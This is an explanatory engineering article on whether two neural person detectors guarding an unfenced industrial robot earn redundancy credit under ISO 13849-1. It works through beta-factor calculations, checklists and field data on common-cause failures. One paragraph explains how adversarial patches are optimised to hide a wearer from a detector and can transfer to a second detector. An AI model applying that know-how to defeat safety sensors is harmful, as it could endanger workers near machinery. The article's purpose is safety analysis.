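# Redundancy credit for two neural person detectors that can be fooled by the same input

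## Two-channel machine safety and neural person detection

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm. On a factory machine, it covers the switch that cuts the motor when someone opens a door and the light curtain that halts a press when a hand crosses the beam. Because parts of these systems sometimes break, designers often add redundancy by building two separate channels, each able to stop the machine if the other fails. Machinery standards let designers claim a lower rate of dangerous failure for a two-channel system than either channel could support alone. This reduction, called redundancy credit, is allowed only if the two channels rarely fail from a single cause.

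The rules were developed around switches, relays and safety controllers, but cameras with neural networks are now being considered for the same work. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a network detects and tracks people near an industrial robot, and the controller slows or stops the robot depending on where they are. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a design intended to achieve a recognised two-channel architecture on inexpensive hardware. Neural networks add a problem that relays do not have, because a network can miss a person even when every component is working properly, and a second network may miss the same person.

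### A robot cell with two detectors

Suppose a robot arm works in an unfenced cell. Two cameras mounted side by side cover nearly the same area of floor, and each feeds a separate computer running its own neural person detector. The manufacturer trained the two detectors, A and B, separately. The robot stops if either detector reports a person, an arrangement engineers call one-out-of-two, so danger arises only when both fail to report someone. A false alarm from either detector also stops the robot, which adds downtime.

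The protected area is the floor within the robot's reach plus a margin for stopping. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, cite 2 metres per second as the usual assumed speed of a moving person. A person moving at that speed covers a metre in half a second, so a robot that takes half a second to stop needs a margin of at least a metre.

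A miss is a detector's failure to report a person who is in the protected area. A shared miss occurs when both detectors miss the same person at the same time. Miss rates for this cell are per approach, where an approach is one entry by a person into the protected area. A camera takes many pictures during an approach, and missing the person in one picture does little harm if the detector reports them in the next. An approach counts as missed when no report comes in time for the robot to stop.

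Suppose, for illustration, that detectors A and B each miss one approach in 1,000. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about one approach in a million. If B missed exactly the people A missed, the pair would still miss one in 1,000, and the second camera, computer and network would add no protection.

### Safety functions, channels and Categories

The main standard for such controls is ISO 13849-1, now in its fourth edition as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). It applies to all kinds of machinery and starts from the safety function. An earlier edition, quoted in the component maker IDEC's *Group safety standards / ISO13849-1*, defines this as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The robot cell's safety function is to stop the robot when a person enters the protected area. That function covers every part from the camera lens to the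 contactors that cut power to the drives.

A channel is one complete path through that chain. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines it as an element or group of elements that implements the safety function independently. Cameras A and B each form a channel with their own computer and contactor. Two networks on one shared computer would not count as two channels, because a single hardware fault could disable both. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about redundant software on single-channel hardware.

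A dangerous failure leaves a channel unable to perform the safety function. Engineers judge each channel separately, so if camera A freezes on a picture of an empty floor, channel A has failed dangerously even though channel B can still stop the robot. If a contactor drops out for no reason, the failure is safe because the robot halts, although the factory loses production.

ISO 13849-1 sorts architectures into five Categories by how they behave when a fault occurs. Hauke and colleagues explain the Categories as defined in the 2015 edition, and the current edition keeps all five.

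| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, basic safety principles | Can lose the safety function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | Can lose it, with lower probability | c |
| 2 | One channel plus automatic testing | Can lose it between tests | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels, some faults detected | Function survives; undetected faults may accumulate and defeat it | e |
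| 4 | Usually two channels, high fault detection | Function survives, also when undetected faults accumulate | e |

The robot cell is intended to be a Category 3 system. A camera and a processor cannot qualify for Category 1 instead, because that category requires well-tried components. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 makes it a binding rule that complex components cannot count as well-tried, according to DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview by Germany's statutory accident insurers.

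Categories 3 and 4 also require measures against common-cause failure, the failure of both channels from one cause. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two standard programmable controllers in a two-channel structure, which an overvoltage in the power supply can disable at the same time. The standard addresses these failures with a checklist and the beta factor, the assumed fraction of failures that have a common cause.

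### Performance levels and the rates behind them

Designers first decide how reliable the safety function has to be, based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed, and whether a person could get out of the way. The result is a required performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Thumm and colleagues name PL d as the common target for robots that share space with people.

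Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of the safety function per hour. Older texts call PFH a probability; the 2023 edition changed the name but not the technical content. The right-hand column below converts each band's upper limit into years of continuous operation.

| PL | PFH (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures at the upper limit |
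|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

These limits look severe when expressed per approach instead of per hour. Suppose people approach the robot ten times an hour and an assessor treats every shared miss as a dangerous failure of the safety function (whether the standard's method allows this is a separate question). PL d then requires fewer than one shared miss in ten million approaches. If the invented detectors above each missed one approach in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same approach one time in a million. At ten approaches an hour, that is 10⁻⁵ shared misses per hour, which meets only PL a.

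A performance level also requires more than a low PFH. Thumm and colleagues tested a camera-based system that predicts where a person could move next, and bounded its dangerous-failure rate at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999 per cent confidence, just inside the PL d band. They call the result necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The bound holds for a test distribution in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. The method also assumes that one person is present throughout and leaves people who enter and leave to future work, whereas the two-detector cell has to detect people entering.

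For hardware, the calculation begins with the dangerous failure rate of one channel, λD. The standard's simplified method treats λD as constant, so that a component is as likely to fail in its tenth year as in its first. The mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFD, is then the reciprocal:

MTTFD = 1/λD

An MTTFD of 30 years corresponds to a λD of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, since a year has 8,760 hours. MTTFD is an average over many devices and is not a guaranteed minimum for any one of them. The failure rates of the parts in a channel add up, because the failure of any part disables the whole channel. If the camera, computer and contactor each have an MTTFD of 30 years, the channel's MTTFD is 10 years.

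The standard also caps the mean time to dangerous failure that a designer may enter for a channel. Outside Category 4, the cap is 100 years, however reliable the parts. One dangerous failure in 100 years is a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in PL c. A single channel without tests therefore cannot reach PL d, so a manufacturer who needs PL d has to add automatic tests, a second channel or both.

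Tests enter the calculation as diagnostic coverage (DC), the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect:

DC = λDD/λD

Here λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect. The standard does not recognise coverage below 60 per cent, and rates it low from 60 per cent, medium from 90 and high from 99. A channel with an MTTFD of 30 years and a DC of 90 per cent still has about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour. Detecting a failure helps only if a safe state follows in time. In a two-channel system, the tests have to find the first failure before the second channel also fails. Hauke and colleagues report that one test per shift has proved suitable for many automatic tests in Category 3.

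One common test compares the two channels. If channel A's camera freezes, the two computers' outputs will sooner or later differ, and the controller can stop the robot and call for repair. But if both detectors miss the same person, both computers report an empty floor and the comparison passes.

### How a working detector misses a person

A neural detector is a long calculation that turns the pixels of an image into a list of boxes, each with a score for how strongly its content resembles a person. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. They collect images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person, run the detector on them, and compute a penalty for each wrong or missing box. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, and adjust all the weights slightly to lower it. After many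 rounds, they freeze the weights and install the detector in the product.

The trained network detects people using patterns that separated them from the background in its training images, not an explicit definition of a person. It is reliable only for scenes that resemble those images closely enough. A worker kneeling behind a pallet may score 0.3, where an upright person would score 0.9. The software keeps only detection boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed people, but it would also make the robot stop for coats, shadows and trolleys.

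Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call such events silent failures, because the detector returns nothing and gives no warning. They ran YOLOv8l, a widely used detector, on 2,693 photographs from the public COCO collection that it had not seen in training. With a score threshold of 0.5, it found 64.3 per cent of the 10,777 people. The result shows how large the effect can be in a detector that has no fault, but it is not an estimate for a robot cell, because COCO is a general photo collection rather than a record of one fixed workplace, the count treats each picture separately, and the scoring rule counts a badly placed box as a miss.

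Terms for hardware failure fit these events poorly. Safety engineers distinguish random failures, such as a capacitor failing, from systematic failures, whose causes can be removed only by changing the design, manufacture, operation or documentation. A detector's miss looks more like a systematic failure, because the same network given the same image will miss the same person again. Replacing the circuit board would not help, but changing the network's weights might. MTTFD and diagnostic coverage describe components that work until they break, whereas a network can overlook a kneeling worker when nothing has broken. The 2023 edition offers little direct guidance on this problem because, according to DGUV's overview, its chapter on software contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

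### Hard scenes and printed patterns

One of the two kinds of input that matter for the pair of detectors is the natural hard input, an unmanipulated scene on which detectors often fail, such as one with a crouching or half-hidden person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often pedestrian detectors miss people in street scenes when particular joints are hidden and when they are visible. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate significantly. The average increase was 21.1 percentage points for ankles, knees and hips, 12.2 for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. The typical case is a pedestrian behind a parked car, with only the head and chest in view. Workbenches and pallets also hide the lower body, but these detectors were trained on city streets, so the figures may differ indoors.

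An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a detector miss the person who wears or carries it. The process resembles training, except that the attacker keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours step by step to push the person's score below the threshold. A crafted input transfers when it also fools a model it was not optimised against. If a pattern made against detector A also hides its wearer from detector B, an attacker who has never had access to B can defeat the whole cell.

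A hardware fault usually begins in one channel, which gives the other channel time to act and the tests time to respond. A kneeling worker or a patterned jacket, however, appears before A and B at the same moment, and networks with similar training tend to share weaknesses. Designers of multi-sensor machines already worry about such similarity. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which combines several pedestrian detectors on an orchard robot, advises against one lidar method partly because its algorithm resembles another already in the design.

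Separate cameras, computers and contactors match the architecture diagram for a Category 3 system. But the second channel reduces risk only to the extent that detector B reports people whom detector A has missed, and separate hardware does not establish how often that happens. What must a manufacturer show before two networks count as two channels?

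## Calculating what a second channel is worth in Category 3 and 4

For hardware failures, a manufacturer can calculate what the second channel is worth. The inputs are how often one channel fails dangerously, how many of those failures the tests detect, how long the control system stays in service, and what share of the failures would disable both channels at once, called the beta factor (β). When the hardware is reliable, β largely determines the result, but it is the input for which engineers have the least evidence.

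The calculation covers only random hardware failures, so a failure of channel A below means a broken camera, computer or contactor, not a detector missing a person.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose each channel of the robot cell fails dangerously at the rate λD. The beta-factor model divides that rate into two parts:

common-cause rate = β·λD

separate rate of each channel = (1 − β)·λD

If β is 2 per cent, out of every 100 dangerous failures of channel A, 98 leave channel B able to stop the robot and two disable B as well. In the model, both channels fail at the same moment in those two cases, so the safety function is lost at once and the whole common-cause rate counts towards PFH.

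The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft guidance *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) calls the justification for assuming that common-cause failures are a fixed share of all failures tenuous, but reports that the two rates are correlated in practice. One explanation it offers is that less reliable hardware needs more repairs, and each repair gives a technician another chance to make the same mistake on both channels.

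A separate failure defeats the safety function only if the other channel also fails before anyone repairs the first. The rate at which this happens follows in four steps:

1. The tests overlook a fraction (1 − DC) of the failures in channel A, so hidden failures arise at the rate (1 − β)·(1 − DC)·λD.
2. Nobody repairs a hidden failure, so the probability that channel A contains one grows with time. After the mission time T, the planned service life, it is roughly (1 − β)·(1 − DC)·λD·T. The average over the mission is half of that.
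3. Channel B fails separately at the rate (1 − β)·λD. Multiplying this by the average probability from step 2 gives the rate at which B fails while A is already out of action.
4. B is just as likely to fail first, which doubles the result and cancels the half.

Adding the common-cause rate gives the PFH of the pair:

PFH ≈ β·λD + (1 − β)²·(1 − DC)·λD²·T

This is the simplified IEC 62061 formula for two identical channels with automatic tests, with one small term omitted. IEC 62061 is a parallel standard to ISO 13849-1 for machine control systems, and its latest consolidated version is IEC (2026). The omitted term, (1 − β)²·DC·λD²·T₂, accounts for a failure that has occurred but will not be found until the next test, where T₂ is the time between tests. With one test per eight-hour shift, it adds about 10⁻¹¹ per hour to the example below, which is negligible.

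Process plants use a formula with the same two parts, described in the workshop slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). It gives an average probability of failure on demand, which suits a shutdown valve that may go a year without being needed. People approach the robot several times an hour, so a failure rate per hour is the appropriate measure.

The common-cause part is proportional to λD and the separate part to λD². If a manufacturer buys components that are ten times as reliable, separate double failures become a hundred times rarer but common-cause failures only ten times rarer, so β matters more as components improve.

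### A worked example

Take two channels, each with an MTTFD of 100 years and a diagnostic coverage of 90 per cent, and a mission time of 20 years. Then λD is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and T is 175,200 hours. With a β of 2 per cent:

common-cause part = 0.02 × 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.28 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

separate part = 0.98² × 0.1 × (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 175,200 = 2.19 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The sum is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, in the PL e band. Hauke and colleagues approximate the PFH of a single channel without tests as λD, so the same hardware would have a PFH of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and reach only PL c. The second channel and the tests together reduce the claimed PFH by a factor of about 25.

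Other values of β give the following results for the same hardware.

| β | Common-cause part (per hour) | Separate part (per hour) | PFH (per hour) | PL band | Reduction from one untested channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 50 times |
| 2% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 25 times |
| 5% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 15 times |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 9 times |
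| 20% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 5 times |
| 100% | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | c | None |

The pair no longer meets PL e once β reaches about 7 per cent. At 2 per cent, common-cause failures and separate failures contribute almost equally. Reducing β further brings little benefit, because separate failures still contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The β at which the two contributions are equal depends on the hardware and is near (1 − DC)·T/MTTFD.

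Hauke and colleagues judge that a β of 10 per cent or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy. The table nevertheless shows a ninefold reduction because it compares the pair with a single channel that has no tests. A single channel with tests that detect 90 per cent of its failures and always stop the robot in time has a remaining dangerous rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Two tested channels with a β of 10 per cent have a PFH of 1.33 × 10⁻⁷, so the second channel brings no improvement. This comparison somewhat favours the single channel, because real test equipment also breaks and a real test may come too late for the person approaching. Still, a useful rule of thumb is that a second channel adds little once β is as large as the fraction of failures that good tests would miss anyway.

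For Categories 3 and 4, the PFH hardly depends on how often people approach the robot. Hauke and colleagues describe it as a theoretical value for comparing the quality of designs and warn against reading it as an accident rate.

### Limits on what good hardware can earn

The 100 years in the example is the cap for a channel outside Category 4. In Category 4 the cap is 2,500 years. ISO/TR 13849-3, a technical report published in March 2026, converts that cap into a minimum failure rate of 4.57 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The caps apply whichever method the designer uses to calculate PFH.

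The caps on MTTFD are meant to prevent designers from using excellent components in place of redundancy and tests. Without a cap, a designer who calculated an MTTFD of 1,500 years for a single untested channel would obtain a PFH of 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the PL e band. One unexpected failure of that channel would still leave the machine without protection.

Category 4 requires high diagnostic coverage, which removes most of the PFH contributed by separate failures of the two channels. With an MTTFD of 100 years, a DC of 99 per cent and a β of 2 per cent, PFH is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and common-cause failures account for about nine tenths of it. With an MTTFD of 2,500 years, they account for more than 99 per cent. The PFH is then only slightly more than β multiplied by λD, so an error in β causes a nearly proportional error in the PFH.

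The robot cell's cameras and computers are unlikely to have an MTTFD near 100 years. If each channel has an MTTFD of 30 years and a DC of 90 per cent, a β of 2 per cent gives a PFH of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the PL d band. Separate failures of the two channels make up about three quarters of that figure. One untested channel of the same quality would have a PFH of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and reach PL b.

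### The checklist behind the 2 per cent

Designers who use the simplified method of ISO 13849-1 add up points from a checklist of eight measures against common-cause failure instead of estimating β. The table gives the points that Hauke and colleagues list for the 2015 edition. The last column shows the robot cell's points, assuming that both channels use the same models of camera, computer and contactor, and that the manufacturer has carried out every other measure it can.

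| Measure | Points | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | 0 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overcurrent, overheating and similar overloads | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 |
| Failure analysis during development, with the results used in the design | 5 | 5 |
| Training in the causes and consequences of common-cause failure | 5 | 5 |
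| Protection against electromagnetic interference or, in fluid systems, contamination | 25 | 25 |
| Protection against temperature, shock, vibration, humidity and similar influences | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

Each measure earns all its points or none. If the manufacturer separates the two camera cables along most of their route but bundles them for the last metre, the separation measure scores zero. Categories 2, 3 and 4 require at least 65 points, and a design that scores less may not use the simplified method. The experts who prepared the method equated 65 points with a β of 2 per cent, and every design that passes receives that value, even one with 100 points.

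The robot cell passes by ten points although its channels are identical. Diversity earns the second most points on the list, but it is optional. The cell does need its electromagnetic protection, because without those 25 points its score would fall to 50. If the manufacturer bought the second camera and computer from another company, it might also be able to claim the points for diversity, because Hauke and colleagues include different manufacturers among their examples of diversity.

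Product standards already require electronic equipment to tolerate electromagnetic interference, but Hauke and colleagues also ask for a check on whether interference could disable both channels together. By their account, a certificate alone is not enough to earn the points for this measure. For instance, a camera may pass its own immunity test and still fail along with its neighbour when a welding machine starts up beside them.

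The 2023 edition keeps the same approach. Its final draft lists the measures under the same headings, from separation and diversity to training and environmental influences, and ISO/TR 13849-3 confirms that its simplified procedure still fixes β at 2 per cent. Both editions remain in use in the European Union. According to IBF Solutions, a supplier of machine-safety software, authorities will presume only until 15 May 2027 that a machine built to the 2015 edition meets the legal requirements that edition covers.

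The 2 per cent figure rests on a simplified checklist, which Hauke and colleagues call a compromise that is "justified empirically, but not scientifically". They consider it virtually impossible to calculate β precisely for a particular control system, especially at the start of a project, when designers need the number. The checklist makes designers deal with known common causes such as shared cables and power surges, but an assessor cannot use it to determine whether a particular machine's β is 1 per cent or 6 per cent.

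### Scoring sensors and logic separately

The checklist in ISO 13849-1 is a simplified version of the one in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, the calculation guidance in the general functional safety standard. Annex D has more questions and several possible values of β. It also treats sensors and logic separately, because a computer usually sits in a protected cabinet while a sensor may be exposed to heat, dirt and weather. In the 1997 draft, the total score converts to β as follows.

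| Score | β for sensors and actuators | β for logic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 10% | 5% |
| From 45 to 70 | 5% | 2% |
| From 70 to 120 | 2% | 1% |
| At least 120 | 1% | 0.5% |

For the same score, a sensor generally receives about twice the β of a logic unit. Under a note in the draft, however, a sensor that contains programmable electronics counts as logic if it is in the same building as the main logic unit. Smart cameras in the robot cell would therefore receive the lower β from the logic column if they are in the same factory hall as their computers, even if only the cameras are exposed to dust and heat.

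Annex D also gives credit for tests that run often enough to catch a common-cause failure while it is still developing. The draft uses the example of a cooling fan that serves both channels. When the fan stops, the two computers warm up at different speeds, and the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. A test every minute would find the first failure and stop the machine while the other channel still works. Annex D therefore uses a lower factor, βD, for failures that the tests can detect:

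common-cause rate = β·λDU + βD·λDD

Here λDU is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and λDD the rate of detected ones. In one of the draft's worked examples, two channels of different design score 59 points before any credit for tests, which gives a β of 2 per cent. With a diagnostic coverage of 90 per cent and a test at least once a minute, the scoring rules raise the score to about 109 points for detectable failures, so βD is 1 per cent. For the 100-year channel, the common-cause rate is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a little over half the rate given by the IEC 62061 formula with 2 per cent applied to every failure.

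The scores are less precise than the extra detail suggests. The IEC draft states that its writers knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures for calibrating the method, and that the tables rest on engineering judgement. A small difference in score can also change β substantially. The draft's example of two identical channels scores 44.5, half a point below the boundary at which β for logic drops from 5 to 2 per cent. The table of examples shows 2 per cent for that score in one row and 5 per cent in another.

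IEC (2010) still describes Annex D as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, count 37 questions in the 2010 edition and report that it gives no basis for the value attached to each. They propose 33 more, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers. The enlarged list includes a question on whether the channels run separately developed embedded software. Their method also caps β according to the company's safety culture, at 10 per cent for a strong one, 20 for a moderate one and 30 for a poor one. Even the lowest cap is five times the value that ISO 13849-1 assumes.

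### What field experience suggests

Maintenance records can be used to check such judgements. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. With help from operating staff, they separated independent failures from those that shared a root cause with other failures in the same equipment group within a specified time. They then proposed new values of β and compared them with those in a 2013 industry handbook.

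| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β in 2013 handbook | β proposed from field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
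| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

Every proposed value is at least twice the handbook's. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. The older values came mostly from expert judgement and from the nuclear industry, so the gap is evidence that experts can underestimate common-cause failures by a factor of two or more, even for equipment they know well.

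The numbers do not carry over directly to a robot cell. Offshore equipment has to withstand salt, corrosion and long periods without use. Some of the installations also recorded no common-cause events for certain kinds of equipment while others recorded many, so an average β can be far off for any one site.

The percentages also cover different failures. Hauge and colleagues counted only failures that automatic tests had not detected, whereas the IEC 62061 formula applies β to all dangerous failures. For the 100-year channel with a DC of 90 per cent, 15 per cent of the undetected failures is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, slightly less than the 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ that the formula gives for 2 per cent of all dangerous failures. So a field value of 15 per cent does not by itself contradict the 2 per cent in ISO 13849-1. The two would conflict if the tests missed many common-cause failures, which can easily happen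 when the main test compares two channels that fail in the same way.

### Calculating with a different beta factor

Until recently, a designer who doubted the 2 per cent value for β had to go outside the ISO 13849 series to calculate with another. ISO/TR 13849-3 now provides formulas in which β is an input. They are based on Markov models, which describe a system by its possible states, such as "both channels working" and "channel A failed unnoticed", and the rates of transition between them. The technical report also allows for mission times other than 20 years, different test rates and channels of unequal quality, whereas the simplified method replaces the MTTFD values of unequal channels with a single average.

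ISO notes that the IEC 62061 equations can be very conservative for two-channel systems with tests, so the Markov formulas may give somewhat lower figures than those above. Even with these formulas, choosing β takes a checklist, field data or a detailed failure analysis of the particular design.

For the robot cell's hardware, the choice of β matters less than the weak evidence might suggest. If each channel has a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years and a DC of 90 per cent, the pair stays within the band for PL d, the usual target, until β reaches about 22 per cent under the simplified formula. That is more than Hauge and colleagues propose for any type of equipment, and eleven times the value in ISO 13849-1.

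## Checking whether the common-cause method covers two networks that miss the same person

With the assumed β of 2 per cent, the robot cell's hardware has a PFH of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the PL d band. The figure would be the same if both detectors missed every kneeling worker, because no input to the calculation depends on what the networks detect, so it can't support a claim about missed people.

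### What the beta factor covers

ISO/TR 13849-3 lists the assumptions behind its Markov formulas, including that the PFH includes no systematic failures. Manufacturers have to address systematic failures by following the relevant requirements of ISO 13849-1. Engineers may use the formulas under other standards, but only for systems that meet the same assumptions.

ISO excludes even some hardware failures, called soft errors, from the rate that β multiplies. Soft errors are temporary corruptions of a chip's memory, caused for instance by a stray particle, and would rarely affect both computers at once.

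The 1997 draft of Annex D, the longer checklist in IEC 61508-6, gives four reasons for covering only hardware, a limit that the 2010 edition keeps:

- The beta-factor model ties common-cause failures to random hardware failures, whereas failures of the whole system may depend mostly on how complex its software is.
- Reports of common-cause failures generally concern hardware.
- The drafters did not think it practicable to model systematic failures such as software failures.
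- They relied on the development rules in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, to make software-related common-cause failures rare enough.

IEC also warns readers not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software.

The reliance on development rules causes the most trouble for neural detectors. Leaving software out of β is reasonable if other rules cover it, and for ordinary programs these include reviews, coding standards and module tests. But ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, notes that developers of machine-learning functions work less from a specification and more from data. In an annex on the IEC 61508-3 rules, ISO/IEC (2024) judges coding standards applicable to the software libraries that run a network but very difficult to apply to the trained model. β therefore leaves out a shared miss because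 software rules are supposed to prevent it, even though those rules hardly apply to the weights that cause it.

A miss resembles both a systematic failure and a performance limitation, and β covers neither. Performance limitations are a subject of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on functions that work as designed but not well enough. For example, a detector specified to find 999 people in 1,000 can miss the remaining person and still meet its specification. The classification affects the remedy, because engineers try to eliminate a systematic fault but compare a performance limit with a target rate.

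### Putting misses into the hardware formula

If an assessor ignores these limits and enters misses as dangerous hardware failures, the IEC 62061 formula can give an impossible result. Suppose detector A misses one approach in 1,000 and there are ten approaches an hour, so it misses 0.01 per hour. With a β of 2 per cent, a DC of 90 per cent and a mission time of 20 years, the formula gives about 1.7 shared misses per hour, but A and B cannot share more misses than A has.

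The formula is an approximation for rare, lasting failures, such as a broken camera that nobody notices for years. A miss ends within seconds, when the worker stands up or walks away, and detector A then works as well as before without any repair.

Other assumptions in ISO/TR 13849-3 fail too:

- **Constant failure rates.** A detector's miss rate can change when the factory issues new workwear or stacks pallets beside the robot.
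- **Repair.** ISO assumes that a repair leaves the channel intact, with its original failure rate. A technician who replaces the computer and reinstalls the same network also reinstalls its blind spots.
- **Frequency of use.** ISO found that the demand rate, which here is the number of approaches per hour, affects PFH only in certain single-channel systems. Twice as many approaches of the same kind would bring twice as many shared misses.

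Tests do not help in the way Annex D envisages either. Its lower factor, βD, depends on a delay between the two channels' failures. A kneeling worker comes into view of both cameras at almost the same moment, so there is no time for a test to detect one failure before the other occurs.

The two problems also differ greatly in frequency. For channels with an MTTFD of 30 years, a β of 2 per cent corresponds to 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ common-cause hardware failures per hour. If the detectors' misses were independent, the cell would have 10⁻⁵ shared misses per hour, about 130 times as many. If B missed everyone A missed, the cell would have 0.01 shared misses per hour, more than 100,000 times as many as the hardware failures.

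### Scoring two networks on the checklist

The ISO 13849-1 checklist contains no question about what the channels detect. A two-channel design can score 80 of the 100 points without any diversity. The robot cell scores 75, which is above the required 65.

The table compares four versions of the cell. In each, a single detector misses one approach in 1,000.

| Version of the cell | Points | β | Approaches missed by both |
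|---|---|---|---|
| One network copied to both channels, same hardware models | 75 | 2% | Close to 1 in 1,000 |
| One network copied to both channels, hardware from two manufacturers | 95 | 2% | Close to 1 in 1,000 |
| Two separately trained networks, same hardware models | 75, or 95 if the assessor accepts the networks as diverse designs | 2% | Unknown; 1 in 1,000,000 if independent, 1 in 1,000 if fully shared |
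| Two separately trained networks, hardware from two manufacturers | 95 | 2% | Unknown, same range |

If both cameras run copies of the same network, their slightly different viewpoints might let one detect a few people the other misses, but cameras mounted side by side capture nearly the same scene. Buying the second camera from another company adds 20 points but hardly improves the chance of detecting the kneeling worker. Training a second network might improve that chance a great deal without adding any points.

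Annex D has more questions but is not much better suited to networks. In the 1997 draft, logic channels earn 2 points if different people designed them without communicating, and 20 if the system has passed tests for interference, temperature, vibration and similar influences. One item that does bear on misses gives 7.5 points to sensors that use different physical principles. A radar, for instance, would not depend on the same visual detail as a camera. But these points lower β for hardware failures and do not estimate how many people both sensors miss.

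An overvoltage can destroy two computers whether or not they run the same network, so these scores are not evidence of a flaw in the checklist as a hardware method.

### Credit for hardware faults

A manufacturer who asks for redundancy credit may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the cell tolerates broken hardware, that its software can be developed less rigorously, or that the two detectors together miss fewer people than one would.

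The hardware claim is the easiest to support. The cell has separate channels and passes the checklist, and its calculated PFH leaves a wide margin for error in β. The cell would keep this credit even if both channels ran copies of the same network, because if camera A freezes, channel B can still stop the robot for anyone its network detects.

That last condition matters because the hardware calculation assumes the surviving channel performs the safety function. Until someone repairs camera A, the cell depends on detector B alone and misses one approach in 1,000, however good the pair was. The cell therefore needs a rule for what happens after a detected fault. The simplest is to stop the robot until the repair.

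### Lighter software requirements for diverse channels

ISO 13849-1 requires more rigorous software development for higher required performance levels. According to Hauke and colleagues, a set of basic measures is enough for PL a and b in the 2015 edition, and further measures of increasing effectiveness apply from PL c to PL e. At PL c, for example, a programmer may write the software specification and have a colleague review it. At PL e, the project manager may have to write it, and a more independent person would take part in the review.

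A second channel does not by itself relax these requirements. They still depend on the performance level required of the safety function, whether the software runs in one channel or both. Hauke and colleagues describe three ways to relax them, all of which require diversity.

| Software | Relief | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded software written for both channels of a PL e function | Developers may follow the PL d rules | Code, design and even specification differ between the channels |
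| Embedded software inside standard industrial components, at PL c or d in Category 2 or 3 | The manufacturer need not show that it meets the standard's software requirements | The two channels use diverse technologies |
| Application software in one channel of a Category 3 or 4 system | Developers may work to one performance level lower | The other channel uses a different technology, such as hydraulics |

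The authors' institute recommends the relief for application software. For standard components at PL a and b, the 2015 edition drops the software requirements without requiring diverse technologies. It does not allow standard components at PL e.

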